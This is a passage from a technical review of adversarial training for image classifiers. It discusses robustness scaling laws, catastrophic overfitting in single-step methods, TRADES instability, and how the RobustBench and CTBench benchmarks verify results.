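A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts performance from the size of the effort. Debenedetti and colleagues measured effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of training. They sorted their runs into 19 equal bins by FLOPs, took the most robust model in each bin, and fitted

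$$\text{accuracy} = C \times \text{FLOPs}^{\,\alpha}$$

The researchers found $C = 50.86$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, with a moderately good fit ($R^2 = 0.76$). Under this law, ten times the computation multiplies robust accuracy by $10^{0.01}$, or about 1.023, so a model at 60% would gain 1.4 percentage points. Carbon emissions rise almost in proportion to computation, with an exponent of 0.95. The researchers therefore conclude that scaling up is neither effective nor efficient.

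The failure to match the published score casts doubt on the law's exponent. The runs span about two orders of magnitude in computation, and the law predicts a total rise of less than three points over that range. The WRN-70-16 with ten attack steps and 400 epochs is at the high-compute end, and its score is 3.7 points below the published one, a shortfall larger than the whole predicted rise.

How much this matters depends on how the models trained with less computation were affected. If every model lost the same fraction of its accuracy, $C$ would be too low but $\alpha$ would be right. If the largest models lost the most, the true curve would be steeper than the fitted one. The paper doesn't give the scores needed to tell, but results from other groups suggest a steeper curve. The law predicts a gain of about 1.2 points from replacing a WRN-28-10 with a WRN-70-16, which needs 7.4 times as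 much computation. DeepMind's models gained 2.9 points from the larger network, and Wang and colleagues' models gained 2.2.

The grid also stopped at 400 epochs and a million generated images, so it left out one of the best uses of extra computation, training longer on more generated images. When Wang and colleagues trained their WRN-70-16 five times as long on 50 million images, its score rose from 65.54% to 70.69%. The 2023 law predicts a gain of about one point for five times the computation. Debenedetti and colleagues noticed that their models improved faster with scale when trained with generated images, and they recommend research on extra data for this reason.

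Their broad conclusion may still hold, because even five points is a small gain for a fivefold increase. But the exponent of 0.01 describes one codebase over a limited range, so it is not a sound basis for forecasting what adversarial training can reach. Their statistical model of recipes has the same limitation. It was fitted to scores from this code, so it would presumably also predict about 60% for the DeepMind recipe.

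### The 2024 scaling laws

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory studied the question again with far more computation. One of them, Bhavya Kailkhura, had also co-authored the 2023 study. The team started from Wang and colleagues' recipe rather than DeepMind's.

They retuned that recipe before running it, searching for the best batch size and learning rate at each amount of data. For up to 10 million images, they used batches of 1,024 and a learning rate of 0.3. Above that, they doubled the batch size and lowered the rate to 0.2, and for 300 million images they lowered the rate again, to 0.1. Without retuning, a scaling curve can flatten simply because settings that suit a small run do not suit a large one.

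The main experiments used eight Wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters and between 5 and 100 million generated images. Most runs showed each image only once. The team also varied image quality, with FID scores from 1.65 to 35.54. They then fitted the test loss, a mixture of clean and adversarial loss, with

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+\text{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+\text{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

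$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. The third is a lower limit on the loss that only better images can reduce. (The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are unrelated to the earlier uses of those letters.) The fitted exponents were 0.24 for network size ($\alpha$) and 0.23 for the amount of data ($\beta$), and the fitted limit for perfect images ($E$) was 0.48. The formula also predicted the losses for two sets of images that the team had left out of the fit.

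Because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal, the best use of extra computation is to increase the network and the data at about the same rate. By this standard, the record model of Wang and colleagues was too large for its amount of training. Bartoldson and colleagues tested the prediction by giving a 79-million-parameter network the same training budget as the earlier 267-million-parameter model. The smaller network scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger one.

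They then trained a WRN-94-16 on 500 million samples, 300 million of them unique, and reached 73.71%, the score that RobustBench lists first. By their formula for computation, this run needed about 34 times as much as DeepMind's 63.62% model. Under the 2023 law, that increase could raise the score by little more than two points. The actual improvement was ten points, though better images and settings contributed.

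The new formula also implies a limit. To turn loss into accuracy, the team fitted a straight line to their results:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

With perfect images and unlimited model size and data, the loss falls to $E = 0.48$, which corresponds to 90% accuracy. With images of FID 1.76, typical of the better generators in the study, the loss falls only to about 0.56, which limits accuracy to about 83%. The researchers estimate that reaching 90% would take about $10^{30}$ FLOPs, roughly a billion times as many as their best model used.

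These limits are less certain than the record score. A second formula, which treats image quality differently, gives a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the limit for perfect images to about 87%. Both figures also come from extending the straight line well beyond any model the team trained.

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for an independent reason why accuracy might level off. Three members of the team tried to classify the 2,629 attacked test images that their best model had misclassified. Their average accuracy over the full test set was 90.46%, assuming that people would classify all the other images correctly. After adding GPT-4's answers, the team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had either made the object unrecognisable or turned it into a convincing picture of something else.

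If that judgement is right, changes of 8/255 do not always preserve an image's true label, as the usual justification for this limit assumes they do. Excluding the invalid images raises the best model's robust accuracy to 79.49%. But the human study was very small, and all the images came from attacks on a single network. The close agreement between the human score and the predicted limit may be partly coincidence.

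The two studies agree that scale alone will not solve the problem, but for different reasons. The 2023 law has no ceiling but rises extremely slowly, while the 2024 law allows for substantial gains from more data, better images and a better balance between network and data before levelling off. The 2024 law deserves more trust because it comes from a codebase that matched and then exceeded the best published scores, and because its predictions were tested with new models.

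Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues later extended the question to other kinds of attack in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They tested 36 existing image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Their attacks, such as coloured geometric masks and image corruptions, use no knowledge of the network and have no fixed size limit. Ten times more training data was associated with a 3.2-point drop in the share of successful attacks, and a model ten times larger with a 13.4-point drop. Larger models also tended to be trained on more data, so neither figure isolates the effect of data or model size.

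They too found that data quality can outweigh quantity. The most robust model, a version of DINOv2 trained on carefully selected images, slightly outperformed the SigLIP models, which were trained on about 155 times as much data from the web. Most of these models had no adversarial training, so the results cannot correct the 2023 exponent or explain the missing 3.7 points.

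## Training runs that fail abruptly: single-step methods and TRADES

The model from the 2023 rebuild scored several points below the published result but was still robust. In some kinds of adversarial training, a larger attack step or even a new random seed can remove almost all of a network's robustness. The best-known case is single-step training, which replaces the repeated attack with one gradient step to save computation. TRADES can also fail, and the usual PGD test may then give the failed model a higher score than a sound one.

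### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training usually uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every colour value by the maximum allowed amount in one step. Each batch then needs two forward and two backward passes, compared with eleven of each for ten-step PGD. Researchers had long dismissed FGSM training because PGD attacks defeated the networks it produced.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, made single-step adversarial training work by starting the step from a random point within the perturbation limit instead of from the original image. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 (a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation and activation before each convolution) on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255. The last column of the table gives accuracy under 50 steps of PGD with ten random restarts.

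| Start of the training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Change left over from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random point | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random point | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random point | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD, for comparison | – | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The best single-step model took 12 minutes to train, compared with 69 minutes for the PGD model. But lengthening the step from 10/255 to 16/255 removed all of its robustness and raised clean accuracy by two points, so choosing between the two step sizes by clean accuracy alone would have favored the model with no robustness.

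Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD drops to zero within a short stretch of training, even on the training images, whereas in robust overfitting only accuracy on attacked test images declines. Wong and colleagues also found that some learning rate schedules and training lengths make a collapse more likely.

A run that is about to collapse can still yield a usable model if training stops in time. Wong and colleagues measured PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images and stopped training when it fell. With early stopping, the run that started from the original image reached 38.86% robust accuracy, and the run with the 16/255 step reached 40.38%. Both models had a clean accuracy of only about 71% because training ended so early.

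### Why random starts fail at larger limits

Wong and colleagues thought random starts helped by making the training perturbations more varied. Without a random start, FGSM changes each colour value by the maximum allowed amount or not at all, so the network never trains on smaller changes.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested both this explanation and the remedy. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at every perturbation limit from 1/255 to 16/255, with five random seeds each. Plain FGSM worked up to 6/255. Random starts, with the recommended step of 1.25 times the limit, extended this to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. The remedy had looked reliable at the standard limit of 8/255, which is close to where it fails.

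Early stopping only partly made up for the collapse of FGSM training. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, FGSM with random starts and early stopping reached 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training. Two-step PGD training also collapsed, though at larger perturbation limits than FGSM.

To test the variety explanation, they altered ten-step PGD so that every colour value ended at one extreme of its allowed range. Networks trained without any intermediate changes still reached 50.64 ± 0.23% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 50.48 ± 0.20% for ordinary PGD. Plain FGSM gave 0.00% on all five seeds.

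Their own explanation is that a random start makes the average change smaller. Suppose the limit is 8/255 and the step is 10/255. A value that starts at +5/255 and moves up stops at the limit, but one that starts at −5/255 and moves up reaches only +5/255. For a limit $\varepsilon$, a step size $\alpha$ and an image with $d$ colour values, the typical length of the whole change is

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2^2} = \sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

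With these numbers, the second square root is about 7.1/255, whereas plain FGSM moves every value by 8/255. If the size of the perturbation is what matters, FGSM with a fixed step of 7/255 and no random start should work as well as FGSM with random starts, and it did. With early stopping, robust accuracy was 45.35 ± 0.48% for the shorter step, 45.60 ± 0.19% for random starts and 36.35 ± 1.74% for plain FGSM.

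### The local linearity mechanism

The size of the change matters because FGSM treats the loss as linear near the image. If the loss is linear, a change $\delta$ raises it by $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient for colour value $i$. The rise is largest when every $\delta_i$ is $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_i)$, which is the FGSM step. If the loss surface curves, the linear estimate is inaccurate a full step away from the image, and its error grows roughly with the square of the distance.

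Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured linearity by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random nearby point:

$$\text{gradient alignment} = \mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\ \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\big]$$

Here $\eta$ is a random change within the limit. The measure is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In an FGSM run at 8/255, the collapse came at around epoch 23:

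| Measured on test images | Before the collapse | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Single-step training minimizes the loss only at the point the step reaches. A network can lower that loss by becoming robust, or by changing the shape of its loss surface so that the step reaches a harmless image. In the second case, the training attack stops producing images that fool the network, so later training has few errors to correct.

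In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) showed how closely the distortion can fit the training attack. They attacked a collapsed CIFAR-10 network with single steps of several sizes. Its accuracy was 38.17% at 3/255, 91.33% at 5/255 and 58.07% at 9/255, so the smallest of these steps did the most damage. Under PGD, accuracy was below 0.2% at all three limits.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the failure at 10/255 in a shallow network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which amplifies small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not trace the failure to a single filter in deep networks.

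GradAlign tries to prevent this collapse by adding a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss. It succeeded on CIFAR-10 at every perturbation limit tested, including 32/255, but training took about three times as long as with FGSM. Robust accuracy still declined slightly in longer runs, which suggests that robust overfitting is a separate problem.

On ImageNet at 6/255, by contrast, the run with random starts collapsed after three epochs, while plain FGSM did not. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat these runs with several seeds, so the reversal may be due to chance.

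### Remedies tested on new data

Other groups proposed many more remedies, mostly tuned on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Teymourian and colleagues reran eleven single-step methods on six datasets, using three seeds for most results. They also proposed a competing method, SORA, so they had an interest in finding weaknesses in the others.

PathMNIST is the most revealing dataset. It contains about 90,000 small training images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. Robust training is possible on it, since ten-step PGD training reached 54.47 ± 0.89% accuracy under PGD-10 with a PreAct ResNet-18 and the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. A network that predicts the same class for every image scores 18.64%, which is that class's share of the images, so any lower score is worse than a constant prediction.

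ZeroGrad and AAER did badly at nearly every setting. ZeroGrad leaves a colour value unchanged when its gradient is smaller in magnitude than a threshold. AAER penalises altered images whose loss is lower than before the step, since these become common during a collapse. It has three weights, and the table lists only the second and third because the first was always 1.

| Method and setting | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 |
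|---|---|---|
| ZeroGrad, threshold 0.35 | 49.47% | 0.86% |
| ZeroGrad, 0.45 (default) | 67.22% | 5.69% |
| ZeroGrad, 0.60 | 78.69% | 8.18% |
| ZeroGrad, 0.70 | 88.13% | 10.43% |
| ZeroGrad, 0.90 | 88.32% | 16.42% |
| AAER, weights 1.5 and 0.15 (default) | 74.86% | 18.84% |
| AAER, 2.75, 5 or 8.5 and 0.55 | 82.26% | 32.58% |
| AAER, 2.75, 5 or 8.5 and 0.75 | 18.64% | 18.64% |
| AAER, 2.75, 5 or 8.5 and 1.5 | 18.64% | 18.64% |

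Every ZeroGrad setting failed. Six of the ten AAER settings produced a network that always predicts the same class, and the default setting was barely more robust than such a network. GradAlign also failed at all five penalty weights tried, reaching at most 8.65% robust accuracy.

The AAER results should be read with some caution. Changing the second weight never altered either accuracy, even in the second decimal place. The second weight should have an effect whenever the third does, according to the method's formula, so the runs may not have varied it properly. The default row is identical to the result for another method, N-FGSM, and elsewhere the paper gives AAER's default PGD-10 accuracy as 23.75%. Some of the paper's AutoAttack scores must also be wrong, because the AAER score for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is 43.96%, higher than the same models' clean accuracy of 33.03%.

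ELLE did much better. It picks two random points near an image and penalises the network if the loss does not change linearly between them.

| ELLE penalty weight | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, PGD-10 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (default) | 79.80% | 40.52% | 83.74% | 45.10% |
| 4,000 | 83.52% | 43.08% | 81.12% | 44.27% |
| 8,000 | 79.55% | 42.77% | 79.10% | 42.63% |
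| 12,000 | 78.82% | 42.87% | 76.55% | 41.35% |
| 16,000 | 77.70% | 44.21% | 74.90% | 40.70% |
| 20,000 | 70.04% | 38.82% | 73.52% | 39.52% |

None of these settings collapsed. Teymourian and colleagues argue that no single weight suits both datasets, but a weight of 4,000 comes close. It raises robustness by 2.56 points on PathMNIST and lowers it by 0.83 points on CIFAR-10. ELLE did fail with a larger network, WRN-28-10. On PathMNIST, all three runs at the default weight produced models that gave the same answer for every image. Higher weights often made the penalty too large for the computer's number format on this network.

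The effect of step size differed more clearly between datasets for N-FGSM, which adds stronger random noise and doesn't clip the result to the perturbation limit. Halving its step size raised robustness on PathMNIST from 18.84% to 37.08% but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 48.73% to 39.84%.

SORA adjusts the step size during training. It compares the gradients before and after the step, which training can obtain with almost no extra computation, and shortens the step when they disagree. With fixed settings, it reached 43.56 ± 1.66% on PathMNIST. Teymourian and colleagues used PathMNIST to calibrate two of SORA's three settings, whereas the competing methods' defaults came mostly from CIFAR experiments. Changing one of SORA's settings from 0.02 to 0.05 lowered its robust accuracy on PathMNIST from 45.56% to 19.90%.

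SORA is also not always the most robust method. With WRN-28-10 on TinyImageNet (200 classes), it scored 14.31% under AutoAttack, compared with 16.58% for N-FGSM. On PathMNIST, ordinary two-step PGD training reached 47.50 ± 0.51% under PGD-10, using three forward and three backward passes per batch where single-step training uses two of each. For a new dataset, that small amount of extra computation may be more worthwhile than a search for single-step settings that work.

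### TRADES models that only appear robust

TRADES can also fail abruptly, even though it normally uses a ten-step attack. Teymourian and colleagues trained it on PathMNIST with the common β of 6. Accuracy under PGD-10 was 51.94% for a PreAct ResNet-18, but a ResNet-18 got exactly 18.64% on all three seeds. The ResNet-18 had learned to predict the same class for every input, which makes the TRADES penalty for changed predictions zero. This failure is easy to notice because clean accuracy was also 18.64%.

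Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found one that is much harder to notice. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with a β of 3, a batch size of 256 and a constant learning rate of 0.1, and kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on validation images. Two runs that differed only in their random seed gave these results:

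| Run | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The unstable model scores higher than the regular one on clean images and under PGD-10, but has about half its accuracy under AutoAttack. Choosing checkpoints by PGD accuracy makes the problem worse, because it favours epochs in which PGD fails. A group that got these two models from two training runs and kept the one with the higher PGD accuracy would discard the more robust one.

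Square Attack, which uses no gradients, should normally be weaker than PGD. Gradient masking is the likely reason when it succeeds far more often than PGD. Li and colleagues therefore counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD-10 was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack.

| β | CIFAR-100, batch 128 | CIFAR-100, batch 256 | CIFAR-100, batch 512 | CIFAR-10, batch 256 | TinyImageNet, batch 256 |
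|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 3 |

With a β of 3 on CIFAR-100, every run failed at a batch size of 128, some failed at 256, and none failed at 512. At a batch size of 128 and the same β, lowering the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.01 reduced the number of failures from ten out of ten to zero. Li and colleagues conclude that more classes make failure more likely. Runs on CIFAR-10 do appear to fail much less often than runs on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, but the datasets differ in more than their number of classes, and TinyImageNet had only three runs per setting.

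The constant learning rate probably exaggerates the risk of failure, since most published recipes lower the rate during training. When Li and colleagues cut it tenfold at epochs 100 and 150, only the three runs with a β of 1 failed. Those runs averaged 28.80% accuracy under PGD-10 and 4.82% under AutoAttack. The CIFAR-10 comparisons between TRADES and plain PGD are probably reliable, at least where researchers used a β near 6 and tested with AutoAttack.

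### Diagnosis and repair

To detect masking during training, Li and colleagues measured how far the attack was from a point it could no longer improve. The measure, called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), is

$$\text{FOSC} = \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x^k)\|_1 - \big\langle x^k - x,\ \nabla_x L(x^k)\big\rangle$$

where $x$ is the original image and $x^k$ is the altered image after $k$ steps. The first term estimates the most that any allowed change could add to the loss, judging by the gradient at $x^k$. The second estimates what the attack's actual change adds. The difference is zero if every colour value has already moved as far as it can in the direction the gradient favours. A large value means that the gradient keeps changing direction and the attack has not settled.

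In one unstable run, FOSC rose sharply at epoch 102, although PGD-10 accuracy hardly moved. In some later epochs, the network classified attacked training images more accurately than unaltered ones. The gradient of the TRADES penalty spiked in several batches as the failure began, while the gradient of the ordinary loss stayed steady. Li and colleagues infer that the network had overfitted to the TRADES attack, which tries to change the network's prediction without using the correct label.

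A further test supports this. It kept the TRADES loss but generated the training images with ordinary PGD, which, unlike the TRADES attack, uses the correct label. The gap between PGD-10 and AutoAttack accuracy returned to normal, but clean accuracy fell to 50.26%, from 53.42% in regular TRADES runs.

Some failing runs recovered by themselves. In one, clean training accuracy dipped and FOSC dropped to nearly zero at epoch 142. Li and colleagues suggest that a difficult batch caused an unusually large weight update that moved the network out of the distorted region.

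Their fix imitates this. After each epoch, the code checks FOSC on validation images. If it is above a threshold, the code adds Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch and refuses to save the current checkpoint as the best. Using the seeds that had failed before, this changed the average results as follows:

| Runs | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
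| Regular | 53.42 ± 0.19% | 24.40 ± 0.06% | 20.09 ± 0.28% |
| Unstable | 54.24 ± 1.02% | 27.63 ± 1.33% | 12.92 ± 3.44% |
| Unstable seeds with the fix | 52.90 ± 0.63% | 24.50 ± 0.23% | 19.99 ± 0.29% |

The repaired models match the regular ones and require almost no extra computation. Adversarial weight perturbation, an established method that smooths the loss surface, did not help. All ten runs at a β of 3 failed with it, compared with seven without it.

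### Gradual losses and abrupt failures

A poor choice of weight decay or activation function usually lowers robustness by a similar amount in every run. The average over several seeds then shows what robustness other researchers can expect, and the spread shows how far a single run may differ from it. When some runs fail abruptly and others don't, the average may not represent either the failed runs or the successful ones.

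Teymourian and colleagues' results for FGSM with random starts on CIFAR-10 show the difference. Each row gives the average of three seeds under AutoAttack. The last column is inferred from the average and spread.

| Network | AutoAttack | Runs that collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 42.48 ± 0.23% | 0 of 3 |
| SENet-18 | 27.49 ± 19.44% | 1 of 3 |
| ResNet-18 | 14.15 ± 20.01% | 2 of 3 |
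| WRN-28-10 | 0.00 ± 0.00% | 3 of 3 |

One of the three ResNet-18 models scored about 42% and the other two scored zero, so their 14.15% average wrongly suggests a method that consistently produces weak models. We can infer the individual scores because no other three scores with that average could have so large a spread. The first and third networks differ mainly in the order of operations inside each block. Depending on the seed, a group that trained each of them once could easily conclude that this order determines robustness, or see no difference.

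Running more seeds makes the average more precise but not more useful, so a report also has to give the share of failed runs. With TRADES, failed runs can even make average robustness look higher. If seven of ten runs fail, as they did with a β of 3 and a batch size of 256, the scores from Li and colleagues imply an average of about 26.7% under PGD-10, compared with 24.4% for the successful runs alone. Under AutoAttack, the same ten models would average about 15%, five points below the successful runs.

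## What two benchmarks check: RobustBench and CTBench

RobustBench, a ranking by Croce and colleagues, tests finished models without retraining them. A method that fails on most random seeds can still produce an occasional good checkpoint, and RobustBench would confirm that checkpoint's score if someone submitted it. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) instead retrained eight published methods in one codebase. Most of these are certified training methods, which are related to adversarial training but aim for provable robustness.

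### How RobustBench tests a model

To enter a model in RobustBench, researchers need a public paper and must send the checkpoint to the organisers, Croce and colleagues, but they don't have to make the checkpoint public. The organisers then run AutoAttack themselves instead of accepting the paper's figure. They may temporarily list a model without its checkpoint if its developers ran AutoAttack, but they mark the score as unverified and can remove it later.

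The model must have gradients that are generally not zero, give the same output every time for the same image, and classify without running an optimisation loop. Defences that break these conditions often make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust. The conditions exclude some families of defences, such as those that add random noise, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this could discourage research on them.

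AutoAttack gives nearly the same score each time it is run on the same model. Croce and colleagues ran it with four random seeds on a WRN-28-10 that Gowal and colleagues had trained, and the score was 62.82%, with a standard deviation of 0.016 points. When Gowal and colleagues trained a similar model ten times, the spread was 0.25 points, about 15 times as large. One test of the WRN-28-10 took 11.8 hours on a single GPU.

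AutoAttack can still miss weaknesses, so RobustBench accepts results from other attacks and reports the lowest robust accuracy found. AutoAttack issues a warning when Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks. Croce and colleagues added this warning because of a 2020 defence called k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the strongest signals in each layer. Its developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and Square Attack with 30 restarts to 7.40%.

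*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a later attack, Margin Decomposition, that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. A RobustBench score is therefore still an upper bound on a model's robustness, although a much tighter one than most papers used to report.

### Published scores that fell

The common test showed that some defences hardly worked. A version of RobustBench's ranking, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, from about the end of 2020 lists four published defences with robust accuracies between 0.00% and 1.35%. Their clean accuracies, between 89% and 94%, do not reveal the problem. Two of the four papers had appeared at leading conferences, ICCV 2019 and ICLR 2020.

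Sound methods lost a few points on RobustBench. The released TRADES model scores 53.08%, about 3.5 points below the figure in its paper, and the model from Rice and colleagues scores 53.42%, compared with a reported 58%. These reductions are larger than the gains of many new methods, so comparing a new model's AutoAttack score with an old model's PGD score could hide a real improvement.

RobustBench also stores checkpoints in its Model Zoo, and anyone can load a model from it with two lines of code. Before the Model Zoo existed, researchers tested new attacks mainly on the models of Mądry and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues, and risked designing attacks that worked especially well on those two. By August 2025, it listed 75 robust CIFAR-10 models for the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

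### What a ranking position leaves open

For each RobustBench entry, Croce and colleagues ask for the paper, its authors and venue, the dataset, the architecture, the attack limit, whether the model used extra data, the number of forward passes, and the clean and robust accuracies. They do not ask for training code, settings, random seeds or the amount of computation. The entry for Rice and colleagues lists a WRN-34-20, but their paper reports a WRN-28-10 for its main CIFAR-10 run. A reader who found the paper through the ranking and copied that run would train a different network from the one listed.

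The 2023 rebuild illustrates the difference between verifying a checkpoint and verifying a recipe. Three of its authors, Debenedetti, Andriushchenko and Sehwag, also co-wrote RobustBench, but their years of experience confirming other groups' scores did not help them find the missing 3.7 points.

An entry's rank is also little evidence of how well the idea in its paper's title works. The 2020 paper by Gowal and colleagues has four CIFAR-10 entries, in 13th, 23rd, 47th and 51st place, with robust accuracies from 65.87% down to 56.82%. All four use essentially the same recipe but differ in network size and in whether they use extra photographs. The plain PGD model of Rice and colleagues is 0.34 points above the TRADES model of Zhang and colleagues, but its network is twice as wide. Pang and colleagues had measured a gain of about one point from that change in width alone, so their order is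 not evidence against TRADES.

Even two models with the same architecture can be hard to compare. A WRN-28-10 trained with a loss called Decoupled Kullback-Leibler scores 67.73%, and the WRN-28-10 of Wang and colleagues scores 67.31%. The difference of 0.42 points is larger than the usual variation between runs of Wang and colleagues' recipe, but it could come from the new loss, a different batch size, more generated images or a longer search for good settings. To find out, someone would have to train both models with everything except the loss kept the same.

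The comparison is easier when a method modifies an already trained network. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) add a step that removes small deviations of a network's internal signals from their average. They tested two strengths of this step on a ResNet-18 that had 51.56% robust accuracy without the step, and measured 53.56% and 55.26%, even under attacks adapted to it.

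On RobustBench, however, all six models with MeanSparse score 0.26 to 2.13 points lower than the best plain model with the same architecture, dataset and threat model. Since RobustBench reports the lowest known accuracy, a stronger attack on the modified networks may explain this. The scores do not support a gain in robustness on large networks, but they do not rule one out for the small ResNet-18.

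### The leading entries

Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, made the latest datable copy of the model list in August 2025. It dates the last change to RobustBench's code to March 2025. The top two models on the ImageNet list used Swin-L, a transformer architecture with roughly 200 million parameters, though new entries may have changed the order since August 2025. One model came from the 2023 paper *MIMIR* and the other from a 2023 comparison of image classifiers by Liu and others.

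| Place | Model | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1st | Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 2nd | Amini and colleagues | WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 3rd | Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| ImageNet, 1st | *MIMIR* | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, 2nd | Liu and others | Swin-L | 78.92% | 59.56% |
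| ImageNet, 3rd | Amini and colleagues | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 58.92% |

The ImageNet scores are for changes of at most 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 limit, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

The CIFAR-10 leader uses an existing defence, the TRADES loss from 2019. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it with a β of 5 and the weight decay of 0.0005 that Pang and colleagues had recommended. They used 300 million generated images and mixed in one CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. Judging by their 70- and 82-layer networks of the same width, this 94-layer network should have about 365 million parameters. Their paper links to a public code page, but a full re-run would take more than 10²¹ floating-point operations, and few outside groups could devote that much computing to checking someone else's result.

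On RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard, the first-place model leads the second by 0.12 percentage points, or six images in the fixed sample of 5,000. Croce and colleagues found that changing the software version could alter a model's clean accuracy by up to 0.16 points, or eight images, so they fixed the versions. The ranking of these two models is not a good reason to prefer one training method over the other. RobustBench's model table has no column for training data or code, so anyone who wants to retrain the *MIMIR* model has to look for both elsewhere.

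### Certified training

When an attack fails, a stronger one might still succeed. Certified training produces networks for which a program called a verifier can prove that no allowed change to an image alters the prediction. The basic technique, interval bound propagation (IBP), sends ranges of values through the network instead of single values. For example, a tiny network might compute $2-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$, with each input anywhere from −1 to 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 2. The output therefore also lies between 0 and 2, and no allowed input can make it negative. In an image classifier, the same arithmetic gives an upper limit on the loss under any allowed change, and training reduces that limit. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy,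 whereas accuracy under an attack is an upper bound.

IBP's ranges become much too wide in deep networks, and training against them restricts the network so heavily that accuracy suffers. Newer methods therefore combine IBP with ordinary attacks. SABR first finds an adversarial example and then applies IBP only to a small region around it. TAPS uses IBP for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest. MTL-IBP, from 2024, mixes the two losses:

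$$L = (1-\tau)\,L_{\text{PGD}} + \tau\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

The weight $\tau$ sets how much the guaranteed limit counts. These methods give up the guarantee during training, but the verifier must still find a proof for each test image afterwards.

### How CTBench retrained the methods

Papers on certified training usually copied older methods' scores from earlier papers, because retraining and verifying them took a lot of computation. The older methods had often been trained for less time, checked with a weaker verifier or tuned less carefully. Mao and colleagues put six certified methods and two kinds of adversarial training into one codebase. For every method, they used the same seven-layer network, which has just over 10 million parameters, and the same verifier, limited to 1,000 seconds per image.

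Mao and colleagues found two faults in how the original code handled batch normalisation. Some programs split a large batch into pieces to save memory, but computed the statistics from each piece instead of the whole batch. Others changed the statistics more than once before a single weight update, so different parts of the loss came from slightly different networks. Mao and colleagues fixed both faults, and remark that a researcher could discover them only by reading the implementations closely.

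CTBench also searched for better settings for each method. For most of the certified methods, it tried up to six strengths of L1 regularisation (a penalty on the absolute size of the weights) and four ways of balancing clean and robust loss. The newer methods also had their own settings to tune, such as $\tau$ in MTL-IBP.

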